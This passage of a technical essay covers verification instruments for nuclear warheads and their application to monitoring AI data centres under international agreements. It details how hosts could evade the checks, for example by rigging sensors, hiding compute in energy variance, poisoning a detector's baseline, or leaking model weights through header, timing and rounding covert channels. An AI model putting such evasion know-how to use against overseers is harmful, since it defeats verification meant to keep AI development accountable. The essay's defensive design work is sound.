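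IBX II always stops at the same number of events, so it does not compare count rates directly, but the welding rods provide an indirect check. If the item's own count rate falls by 10%, the rods supply a larger share of the 262,144 events. In the plutonium template, the eleventh bin has 2,045 counts, mostly from thorium. It would gain about 200, which alone adds about 20 to χ². With a genuine item, moving the detector back from 1 metre to 1.05 metres would have much the same effect. The inspector therefore has to control the distance carefully, which is difficult if a closed container hides the item's exact position.

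The instrument also has no reported test on plutonium. Glaser and colleagues used plutonium data from their 2017 measurements of the 4.5-kilogram ball at the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada, but they attribute those measurements to the earlier IBX system. In 100 repeated measurements, χ² stayed well below 30. This is good evidence that the twelve-bin comparison accepts a genuine plutonium item, but it does not show that the comparison rejects an altered one or that the Apple IIe can collect the data.

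### A secret template on a punched card

The host wants to keep a real warhead's twelve template numbers secret, while the inspector needs to know that the host does not change them between inspections. Glaser and colleagues propose storing the numbers as holes in a punched card, which a simple electromechanical device can read.

The card holds 512 bits. The twelve numbers take up 288, at 24 bits each, and a checksum to detect reading errors takes up 16. The host fills the other 208 with arbitrary values. The instrument reads the card and displays its hash, which the inspector writes down. The arbitrary bits stop the inspector from working out the template by hashing many plausible ones. The inspector then chooses a reference warhead, and the instrument compares it with the template on the card. If the warhead passes, both parties accept the card, and at every later inspection the inspector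 checks that the instrument displays the same hash.

Electronic storage normally reveals all of the template or none of it, but with a card the host can reveal selected parts by covering the rest with a mask. For example, a 24-bit number below 8,192 begins with eleven zeros, so a mask with openings over only those eleven positions proves that the count is below 8,192 without revealing its value. The host could also uncover the whole eleventh bin. The inspector knows roughly how many counts the welding rods should produce there, and could notice if somebody had hidden a radioactive source near the detector to distort the calibration.

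A rigged instrument could display the expected hash no matter which card it read. The hash also gives the instrument 512 bits of output, compared with one bit for a pass light, and a rigged program could use them to display the template in encrypted form. The host can prevent this leak by calculating the correct hash in private and comparing it with the display before the inspector sees it. Both parties also have to check the added code.

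### Attacks and alternatives since 2019

In Princeton Engineering's article, Glaser presented IBX II as a benchmark and asked whether others could make it simpler or defeat it. In 2017, Kütt and Glaser had listed the study of possible attacks as future work, along with a radio-proof enclosure and corrections for background radiation and detector drift. Their 2019 paper reports no attempt to defeat the instrument. The closest thing to a public test was the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers tried to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code for an imaginary information barrier. The contest did not involve IBX II, whose program is in assembly language.

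Kütt and Glaser also suggested that the inspector could bring the instrument, or that the parties could acquire it together, because secrets are hard to leak unnoticed through a computer with so little capacity. The host would still have to certify the instrument, including the Apple IIe's spare memory.

Sandia engineers have since chosen an FPGA instead of a microprocessor. Brotz and colleagues argue that all but the simplest measurements need a complex processing device, and they prefer an FPGA because it has fewer unneeded functions. This is a good argument against the processor in IBX, but a weaker one against a 6502, which has few functions to remove. However, IBX II handles only one simple kind of measurement, while Sandia wants its reprogrammable instrument to work with different sensors.

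Kowitt and colleagues go further than Kütt and Glaser by removing the processor. They write that vintage computers "ease but do not eliminate" the problem, because inspectors must still authenticate the stored software. Their instrument sends pulses of neutrons through the item. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, and uranium-235 strongly absorbs those that would arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. A capacitor that charges at a constant rate acts as the clock. Two comparators monitor its voltage and let the detector's signals through only between 54 and 58 microseconds. A row of lights shows the count in binary.

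The operators repeat the measurement between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium absorbs few neutrons, and divide the first count rate by the second. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six times the combined uncertainty. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps the inspector from calculating the item's composition from the counts. People, rather than the instrument, compare the counts with those of the reference item. Only 15 of the circuit's roughly 500 components carry the raw detector pulses, which are the most sensitive data.

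The analogue circuit's simplicity limits its performance more than IBX II's does. The circuit measures one time window at a time, so tracing the shape of an absorption line with ten narrow windows takes about ten times as long as measuring one. Changing the window also requires physically adjusting the circuit, whereas IBX II's bins can be changed in its program. The neutron generator was also unstable. Its count rates varied by more than 15% within a single day, and Kowitt and colleagues based their main result on the two days without this problem. They have not yet tested plutonium, and they leave authentication of the generator, detector and high-voltage supply to later work.

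## Applying the method to AI data centres

A warhead inspector measures one object for a few minutes. Under an agreement on AI, an inspector might have to account for months of work by thousands of chips, while the host keeps its models and data secret. In an example from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), such an agreement might require a developer to test how much a powerful model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely.

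### Which computations ran

The host would declare what its AI chips did and provide the training code, the data and the finished model in a form that keeps them confidential. The inspector would then have to find out whether the chips did the declared work and whether they also did undeclared work. Testing the declared models against the rules and searching for hidden data centres are separate tasks.

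Baker and colleagues describe four technical ways to check a known data centre:

- The AI chip records its own work and signs the record.
- Network taps copy data that passes between chips or servers, or between the data centre and the outside world.
- Analogue sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power draw, and the inspector compares them with what the declared work should have caused.
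- Separate computers repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same results.

The last two work best together, because repeating the work shows that the declaration is genuine, and the sensors show whether the chips did more than was declared.

An inspector can tolerate larger errors in a data centre than in a warhead inspection, where missing even one fake matters. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a method that misses the work of a few dozen chips can still be useful.

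### Rules for taps and sensors

External devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues want all parties to use identical devices that are as simple as possible. The designs should be open-source, and all parties should vet them and perhaps develop them jointly.

The warhead instruments are also simple and open. Using identical devices makes sense because each party to an AI agreement would probably be both host and inspector. A government that hid a function in the shared design would also be installing it in its own data centres, where the other side might find and use it.

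The host would oversee the manufacture of the devices, scan them, take a random sample apart and limit what data the devices can send. The inspector could use suppliers it trusts and enclosures that show tampering, and regularly examine a random sample. Overseeing manufacture is hard to combine with buying parts anonymously, because the staff of a supervised factory know what its products are for.

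Random sampling works better here than with a single warhead instrument. To hide the work of 1,000 out of 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor, a host would have to rig about 1,000 sensors. If the inspector dismantles 50 sensors at random, the chance that all of them are clean is about 0.9^50, or 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the laboratory can recognize a rigged sensor. It doesn't apply to a tap on the data centre's only outside link, where rigging one device is enough.

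### The AI chips' own security features

An AI chip has the most direct view of its own work. Some chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let only approved system software run, and Confidential Computing, which can let several parties run an agreed program on their secret data without showing the data to one another. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current and upcoming chips are robust enough, for several reasons:

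- Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module.
- Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia's chips lack a separate region used only for security.
- Security can slow a chip down or delay its release, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to give it less attention.
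- The inspector may distrust the chip's designer and factory, and the host controls the building where the chip runs.
- Replacing chips with a hardware flaw would be expensive. Four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They allow that existing features might still prove good enough.

The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these weak evidence against an adversary, because they were designed for finding faults and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari also reviews a proposal to add thousands of small licence-checking blocks to each chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. But a block could still have more than nine times as many transistors as a 6502, and the inspector would also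 have to examine how it connects to the rest of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes sealing an extra "guarantee processor" into a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor's design would be public, so that independent researchers could look for back doors. However, the processor would also have to handle many kinds of rules and accept new firmware after installation. Updates make sense for rules that will change, but they conflict with the write-once program memory that Geelhood and colleagues recommended for warhead instruments.

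### A network link and a 1 MHz processor

External devices avoid many of these problems, but a tap has to keep up with the data. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits (12.5 billion bytes) per second. If a 1 MHz processor takes four clock cycles to read a byte, it can read 250,000 bytes per second, which is 50,000 times too slow even before it analyses or stores anything. The same traffic would fill the 64 kilobytes of memory in IBX II's Apple IIe in about five microseconds, or five clock cycles of its 6502 processor.

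Links inside the data centre are faster. The rates for them in this table are the rough figures that Baker and colleagues give.

| Position of the tap | Bytes per second | How many times too slow a 1 MHz processor is |
|---|---|---|
| One link to the outside world | 12.5 billion | 50,000 |
| Between servers | About 100 billion | 400,000 |
| Between an AI chip and its memory or other AI chips | About 1 trillion | 4 million |

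Taps closer to the chips can monitor more of their work but are harder to install, because an AI chip often shares a package with its memory and Nvidia's connections between chips are proprietary. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the inspector also needs a way to use the host's keys without exposing the host's secrets.

A 1 MHz processor could not keep up with the outside link even if the link were slowed. Cankaya estimates in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that 100,000 AI chips serving customers at full capacity would send 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) per second. This takes about 400 gigabits per second because each token is sent separately with a lot of extra data around it. A model with 150,000 different tokens could send each one as a bare number of about 17 bits. That would cut the total to 3.4 gigabits per second, which is still 1,700 times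 too fast for the processor.

Recording only a random sample leaves less data to store and analyse. The tap still needs fast electronics at the front, because they have to receive the whole signal to find where each packet of data begins.

### Turning light into bits

Fast links generally use optical fibre, so a tap first receives light rather than bytes. Suppose one beam carries the full 100 gigabits per second and each pulse encodes two bits as one of four brightness levels. A new pulse then arrives every 20 picoseconds. The converter in IBX, the first Princeton instrument, takes 125 million measurements per second and would need to be 400 times faster to measure each pulse once.

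Pulses spread out in the fibre and overlap, so the receiver has to do more than measure brightness. It has to find the rhythm of the pulses, correct the distortion and work out which brightness level the sender used. Cankaya points out that this takes a complex digital signal processor, even if the logic behind it is simple. A pattern in the light could trigger a hidden switch in that processor, which would alter the bits before they reached the inspectable part of the tap. Securing the supply chain of such a processor takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one party has to trust it.

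The tap can use a passive splitter, which divides the light between two fibres. Some splitters are just two strands of glass fused together, with no transistors or firmware. A splitter doesn't decode the signal, so the parties still need a signal processor at the end of each fibre. Cankaya and colleagues use splitters in their Secure Gateway Device to let each party watch the traffic with its own equipment.

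Fast hardware is inexpensive. Cankaya writes that a network card or FPGA costing a couple of thousand dollars can process more than 800 gigabits per second. But the closed silicon in these devices is much harder to check than an 8-bit processor.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Power sensors need much less processing speed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that measures a whole facility's power 20 times per second. A 1 MHz processor would have 50,000 clock cycles for each measurement, more than enough to read and store it.

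The reading is hard to interpret because the energy needed for an operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100 and found values from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. The number format made the biggest difference, as arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers takes much less energy than with 32-bit fractions. Multiplying zeros also takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers.

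A host can use this variation to hide work. The inspector has to allow for the highest energy that the declared work could honestly have used. The host does the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on hidden operations:

*H* ≤ [(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *D* + Δ*E*] / *c*

Here *H* is the number of hidden operations and *D* the number of declared ones. The highest and lowest energies per declared operation are *r*₁ and *r*₀, and *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the energy the machine uses for everything besides computing. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

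Suppose the inspector has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers and filled 42% of the machine's capacity. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the host can save up to 1.09 picojoules on each. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the energy saved on each declared operation can power about 2.1 hidden ones. The host could therefore run hidden operations equal to 90% of the machine's 16-bit capacity, and the uncertainty in the other energy use adds 26%. The total of 116% fits into the remaining 58% of the time because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

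This is a worst case, and perhaps no real schedule could combine all the savings. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy, and the dishonest ones hid up to 41% of the machine's capacity. In these tests they read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would have its own errors and record the power lost in conversion and cooling.

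The inspector can narrow the range by repeating the declared work and measuring its energy use. This reduces the worst case to 34%, but only if the inspector knows the clock speed and voltage at which the host ran the work. No deployable method can establish these, and without them the worst case stays near 100%. With them, the worst case falls further, to 5.9%, if the hidden work resembles two pieces of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured and the chip's other energy use stays within the range for a card with work loaded.

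They have not extended these limits from one chip to a whole data centre. If the 5.9% limit applied to a cluster of 50,000 chips, a host could still hide 2,950 chips' worth of computing, which is on the scale that Baker and colleagues want to detect.

### Recognizing work by its current

A sensor may be better at showing what kind of work a chip does than how much it does. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) thought classifying work by its power draw would probably be difficult against a determined host, but could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

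*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related idea on one Nvidia H200. A coil around the supply cable responded to changes in the current, and an oscilloscope recorded the signal about 200,000 times per second. Software learned the current's normal patterns during declared work (answering requests and idling) and raised an alarm when the current deviated from them, so it needed no examples of hidden training.

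The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches with hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with that false alarm rate, inspectors would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

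The recording of declared work has the same role as the template in a warhead inspection, and the inspector has to know that it is genuine. Kimpson showed that a host could make one form of hidden training undetectable by secretly training a model during part of the recording. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold was enough. The altered threshold caused no extra alarms during declared work, so nothing would have alerted the inspector.

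The test covered one chip running a small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. At two bytes per measurement, the oscilloscope produced about 1.6 times as much data as a 1 MHz processor can read. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, so a slower recorder might be enough, but that needs testing.

The inspector could analyse the recording on its own computer, if the host lets the recording leave the site. The host may object, because researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic signals of the chips running them. An information barrier would protect the host but add another device that the inspector has to check.

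### How simple, public and anonymous each instrument can be

| Instrument | Simple | Public | Anonymously bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip's own security features | No; they depend on a chip with tens of billions of transistors | Mostly closed, though an added security processor could be open | No; the host already has the chips |
| Network tap | Only the splitter and some of the logic | The board and logic, but not the fast signal processor | Possible in small numbers |
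| Power sensor | Yes, if the analysis takes place elsewhere | Yes, apart from a few common chips | Yes, unless each AI chip needs one |
| Computer that repeats AI work | No | The software, but not the AI chip | Difficult |

Power sensors are the most similar to the warhead instruments. Electronics laboratories of all kinds buy current probes and oscilloscopes, so a supplier could infer little about the purpose of a small order. Giving every AI chip its own sensor, however, would require a production programme too large to hide, since Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per server rack as a cheaper option, though with wider error margins.

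The method is least suited to computers that repeat AI work. An H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502, and its successors have more. At ten seconds per transistor, a person would need about 25,000 years to check an H100.

A simple processor can't take over the work either. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A processor running at 1 MHz and performing one such operation per cycle would take almost ten years to do what an A100 can do in one second. A 6502 at that speed would take even longer, because it needs many cycles for a single multiplication.

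Buying the chips anonymously is also harder than buying a microcontroller anonymously. Only a few leading designs exist, so a saboteur can guess which one the inspector needs. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari also describes proposals for cloud companies to check who uses large amounts of computing power, which would make it harder to rent the chips unnoticed.

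### Repeating the work without trusting one AI chip

Scher and Thiergart describe a computing facility trusted by both parties as "a tall order". But the inspector only needs to repeat a sample of the work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a host that falsifies one record in 1,000. The checks only show whether the declared work is genuine, so the inspector still needs sensors or taps to detect undeclared work.

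With so few checks, the inspector can use slower hardware from a supplier it trusts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host convert its program to run on this hardware. If the results roughly agree with those from the host's type of chip, a hidden function can't have changed them much. The inspector could also compare chips from several makers, since separate companies are unlikely to have built in back doors that falsify a result in the same way. A government with influence over several makers might still get them to do so. One specialist Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to a chip's design. One of them might therefore report it.

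These comparisons are rarely exact. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the inspector has to accept small differences. A rigged chip could keep its changes within that allowance. The parties could require exact agreement for work that uses only whole numbers, but much AI work does not.

Emulation avoids using an AI chip by running software on an ordinary processor that imitates the host's chip step by step, including its rounding. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues that emulation costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real chip and is practical only on a very small scale.

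Checking a few thousand records by emulation may be affordable. Suppose each record covers one second of one chip's work. Emulating 3,200 records would cost as much as running one AI chip normally for 32 million seconds, or about a year. Running a cluster of 10,000 chips for three months costs 2,500 times as much, so the emulation would add about 0.04%. The inspector could run the emulation on common processors, which are much easier to buy anonymously than AI chips.

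Nobody has yet built an emulator for this purpose. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing models of the type of arithmetic unit used in the H100, which engineers would have to extend to cover whole AI programs. The emulator also needs the data the chip received from its neighbours during the second in question. The inspector can take this data from the host's records, which may be false, or from a tap between the chips, but a 1 MHz processor is up to four million times too slow for the tap.

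## Arranging the instrument so that no processor needs joint trust

A network tap needs a fast signal processor that nobody can check completely, but the host and the inspector do not have to rely on the same one. Each can use its own processors to monitor the other's. The only parts both must trust are then those that make this monitoring possible, which on an optical link can be a piece of fused glass.

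Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device on this principle. It covers every link between a data centre and the outside world and sends the inspector hashes of the passing data, while the data stay with the host. The inspector can later choose a hash and require the host to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work. The device must also stop the host from smuggling out the results of undeclared work in details the hashes do not cover.

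### A packet's route through the gateway

Customers' requests normally reach a data centre encrypted. The host's equipment decrypts them and passes them to the gateway, which stands in front of the network leading to the AI servers. Answers return by the same route. The data travel in packets, each with contents and a header containing addresses and other delivery details.

An answer on its way out goes through five stages:

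1. The active warden, a processor that rewrites traffic, replaces every part of the header that the sender could choose freely.
2. The warden holds the packets back briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and sends them on at fixed times.
3. Splitters copy the light to two checking devices, one for each party, which confirm that the warden followed the agreed rules.
4. The inspector's hash processor calculates one hash for each agreed group of packets, using only their contents.
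5. The host's re-timer receives the hashes and sends them to the inspector at fixed times.

Any free choice can carry a message. A computer that opens a connection picks a source port, the number to which the other side addresses its reply. An outside customer who works for the host could pick port 5000 to send a 0 and port 5001 to send a 1. At 1,000 requests per second, this would carry about 10 megabytes a day into the data centre. A server that opens a connection to the outside typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so each choice could carry nearly 15 bits out.

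The warden can set some fields to a fixed value, such as zeros in the padding of short packets, but others have to stay unpredictable. TCP, the usual method for sending data reliably over the internet, numbers the data from a 32-bit starting value. An attacker who can guess this value may be able to insert false data into the connection, so the warden replaces it with a random number. It then has to adjust the numbering of every later packet and remember the original port so that replies reach the right place. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection, so 1,000 simultaneous connections need about three times the memory of the Apple IIe in IBX II.

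A sender can also encode a message in the gaps between packets, or in properties of the light that a normal receiver ignores, such as its polarization. A re-timer removes these signals by turning the light into bits and sending new light at fixed times. The inspector's hash processor could leak the host's secrets in the same ways, so the hashes pass through the host's re-timer.

### Who relies on each part

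| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters, and isolators that let light pass in only one direction | Both | Both can inspect them |
| Active warden | Neither | Each party's checking device compares the traffic with the rules |
| Checking devices | Each party relies on its own | Each party has one |
| Hash processor | Inspector | The host recalculates every hash from its own copy of the data |
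| Re-timer | Host | The hash processor compares what the re-timer sends with its own output |

A checking device that reads only the bits would miss a signal that the warden added to the polarization of the light. A host that built the warden could use such a signal to get data out. It would be safer for the inspector to supply the warden, because the host's own equipment receives the outgoing light next and passes on only the bits.

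### Random numbers from two parties that distrust each other

If one party alone supplied the warden's random numbers, it could hide messages in them. The two parties' devices therefore produce the numbers together, using a coin-flip protocol. Suppose they need four random bits:

1. The host's device picks 1011 and the inspector's device picks 0110. Both keep their choice secret.
2. Each device adds a long random string to its bits, calculates the hash of the two together and sends the hash to the other device. This commits it to its choice. Without the added string, the other device could hash all 16 possible choices and see which one matched.
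3. After both hashes have arrived, each device reveals its bits and its string. The other device recalculates the hash and would notice if the bits had changed.
4. Both devices compare the two choices bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 1101.

If at least one device picked at random, all 16 results were equally likely. Without the commitments, the device that answered second could force any result. For example, if the inspector's device answered 0110, a host that wanted 0000 could also answer 0110.

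The device that reveals its choice last still learns the result before the other does. If the result is unwelcome, it could refuse to reveal its choice and pretend to have failed. One such refusal without consequences would raise its chance of getting a particular value for a single bit from 50% to 75%, so the parties have to count refusals.

Cankaya and colleagues have the devices produce the numbers in bulk beforehand, so the packets don't have to wait for them. The warden uses the numbers in strict order. Both devices hold the numbers before the warden uses them, so neither should have a connection over which it could pass them on.

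### Hashes that the inspector cannot guess

A hash can reveal very short contents. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, and everything else in the packet were predictable, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. A chip built for Bitcoin mining can calculate about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month, enough to try every plausible sequence of six tokens if only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or calculating one hash for a group of, say, 100 packets.

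Larger groups also reduce the number of hashes to store, but each check takes more work. Suppose a hash covers 150 packets with one token each. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The secure facility has to reproduce both to check that hash.

Storage is affordable even with one hash per token. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the host would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of its own data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives for the host's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

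### Cost and remaining leaks

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, and a single 100-gigabit link is about 2,600 times faster. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to cost less than the labour. Hashing is the easy part, because by their calculation an FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second with 13% of its lookup tables. Other researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to act as a warden at 100 gigabits per second, but they assume that one party can be trusted to run it.

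The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. A language model chooses among likely tokens partly at random. The inspector can require an agreed seed for these choices, but rounding differences can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. If the check tolerates such changes, the host can use them to encode about 0.1 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens per second from each of 200,000 chips, this is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer.

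Timing is easier to limit. A 100-gigabit link can carry about 625,000 small packets in 10 milliseconds, so the number sent in each 10-millisecond interval can encode about 19 bits, or 1,900 bits per second. Packet order could carry far more. If any of 1,000 connections could supply the next packet, each position in the queue would encode about ten bits, or about 600 megabits per second on a full link. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by giving each connection a fixed number of packets and a fixed place in the order.

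The host can also encode information by faking breakdowns. At the failure rate Meta reported for a large training run, 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. By choosing where to break off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the host could encode about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,250 bits a day, equivalent to 156 characters of text.

The gateway does not limit messages hidden in customers' requests, because rewriting the requests could change their meaning. The host could therefore still send orders for undeclared work into the data centre, and the gateway only makes it harder to get the results out.

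### Separating fast chips from security-critical logic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) extends the approach to a complete inspection system. This working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, limits joint trust to three kinds of analogue part: splitters that duplicate the light, data diodes that let it travel in only one direction, and enclosures that keep signals from bypassing the taps.

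The parties can make a data diode more convincing by leaving out any part that could carry data backwards. The sending side has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving side has no laser. Splitters on both sides let the host confirm that nothing comes back.

After the taps produce hashes, Cankaya proposes evaluating the data behind them on at least three small computer clusters in an isolated room in the host's building. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. All the clusters receive the same data and repeat the same work, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

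These clusters need powerful AI chips, which no party can check completely. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into an instructor, a small device that its owner trusts, and an executor, a fast commercial chip that its owner does not have to trust. The instructor gives the executor the inputs of the declared work but withholds the host's claimed result, so that a rigged executor cannot simply repeat it. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the claim.

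Withholding the result from the executor works only if the executor cannot find it elsewhere. The host supplies the inputs, which can include free-form text, so it could hide a false result in them for a rigged executor to copy. Using executors from several manufacturers would make this harder, as would running some of the checks in emulation on ordinary processors.

The system also depends on repeating the work exactly, which would close the 40-megabit leak too. Cankaya wants the host to record everything that affects rounding: the chip model, the model's exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last item changes while the model is answering requests. Cankaya and colleagues left software emulation of the host's chips to later work, but Cankaya has since demonstrated it for Qwen3 4B, a small language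 model. The emulator is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

### Where simple, public and ordinary parts still matter

The shared parts have to be the simplest, because both parties rely on them. Cankaya wants them to be quick to replace, so that either party can take one to a laboratory at any time. This avoids the usual difficulty of random selection, because a glass splitter stores no secrets and the host has little reason to keep it.

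Cankaya would also keep the taps simple by giving them fixed logic and no software. The taps would read a packet's structure but never interpret its contents. Ideally, several taps from separate supply chains would calculate the same hashes. An instructor can be small too. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, an earlier project whose FPGA checked an untrusted processor's results and needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

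Both parties must have access to the gateway's design, because the host must know exactly how to recalculate each hash. But a government that knows the design could build a replica and rehearse attacks on it in secret. Cankaya accepts this risk because a party that cheats on a treaty wants to go unnoticed, and its attack would have to get past every check each time, since one failure could expose it.

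Anonymous purchase matters most for the chips that one party must trust. Cankaya's rule is that a party should distrust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home. But many states have no factory for advanced FPGAs and would have to buy them. Their practical substitutes for home manufacture are anonymous purchase, independent suppliers and laboratory checks. The executor, by contrast, can be an ordinary AI chip from a known seller.

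### Keeping the secret out of the electronics

The gateway still lets the inspector's hash processor handle the host's secret data. In their 2014 paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston avoid this by using an instrument that never measures the secret. A zero-knowledge protocol proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an inspected warhead matches a reference warhead.

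The method uses bubble detectors, which have no electronics. Neutrons passing through them leave visible bubbles. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), describe how the host puts some bubbles into each detector before the inspection:

*N*(preload) + *N*(expected) = *N*(max)

*N*(max) is a total that both parties know, such as 1,000. If the host expects 400 bubbles in the detector behind one part of a genuine warhead, it secretly preloads that detector with 600. After the measurement, the detector should contain about 1,000, with a random variation of about √1,000, or 32. Every detector behind a genuine warhead gives the same average total, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from the totals.

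A host with a fake that lets through 500 neutrons could prepare one detector with 500 bubbles for the fake and another with 600 for the reference warhead, so that both totals come to 1,000. To prevent this, the inspector decides which detector goes with which object. If the inspector swaps them, the totals are 1,100 and 900, and each differs from 1,000 by about three times the normal variation. The host has a one in two chance of avoiding a swap in each round, and a one in 32 chance of avoiding one in all five of five rounds.

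Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. They used seven detectors and summed ten exposures for each pattern, giving an *N*(max) of about 1,191. A matching pattern gave totals consistent with chance. The method clearly detected three of the four altered patterns. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a deviation that would occur by chance 1.3% of the time, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests.

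Some electronics remain. The experiment needed a neutron source, and Philippe and colleagues counted the bubbles in photographs. In their protocol, each party monitors the source with its own apparatus, much as each party checks the gateway's traffic with its own device. Counting poses less of a secrecy risk than in an ordinary instrument, because by then the totals contain no secret if the objects match.

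However, the counts can reveal information about the warhead if something goes wrong. In the Sandia review *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that the preloads would be visible if the neutron source never switched on. In the example, a total of 600 would then reveal that the warhead lets through 400 neutrons. A slight misalignment could expose the edges of components, and small errors could add up over many inspections. Mixing the detectors before counting would hide their positions, but the spread of the totals might still reveal something.

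The inspector also needs a trustworthy reference warhead at every inspection, because a set of identical fakes would pass. Marleau and colleagues still valued choosing the detectors late, because it reduces how much the inspector has to authenticate the equipment.

A filter can also hide the secret physically. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the neutrons pass through both the warhead and a filter whose composition the inspector does not know. The inspector can work out at most the combined material of the two. According to the paper's calculations, one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make that information useless for finding the warhead's design. Kowitt and colleagues' uranium foil serves the same purpose as this filter.

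These methods suit warhead inspection because the inspector only has to know whether two objects match. An AI inspector needs to know which computations took place, and their results change with every request.

### Site control, faults and evaluation

Splitters protect the host and the inspector only if all traffic passes through them. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, the devices they touch, the tap cables and the outer perimeter. Sensors would monitor the servers for radio and sound signals, and filters would block signals on the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

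At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out, but a 3,000-character page of text would take 24 seconds. This limit protects well against the theft of a newly trained model, but poorly against a host that uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose and needs only a short answer.

Each party also has to secure its own chips, including the signal processors. The inspector's chips are in the host's building, and if the host had time alone with them, it would count as their supplier under the rule of last sole control. Guards and cameras have to prevent such access for as long as the equipment is in use.

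When two devices disagree, the parties need to find out why. A false declaration could cause a mismatch, but so could a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. If a site runs 3,000 checks a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an innocent failure, it will have about one such failure a year. A hundred such sites would have about two a week. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on steps for investigating the rest, but doesn't specify those steps.

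Deliberate faults can also leak secrets. The inspector's cluster could send one bit by disagreeing on purpose, because the inspector would notice the missing result. The parties therefore need a limit on faults. It is also hard for the inspector's hash processor to raise an alarm if the host's re-timer changes a hash, because its only link to the inspector runs through that re-timer. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem.

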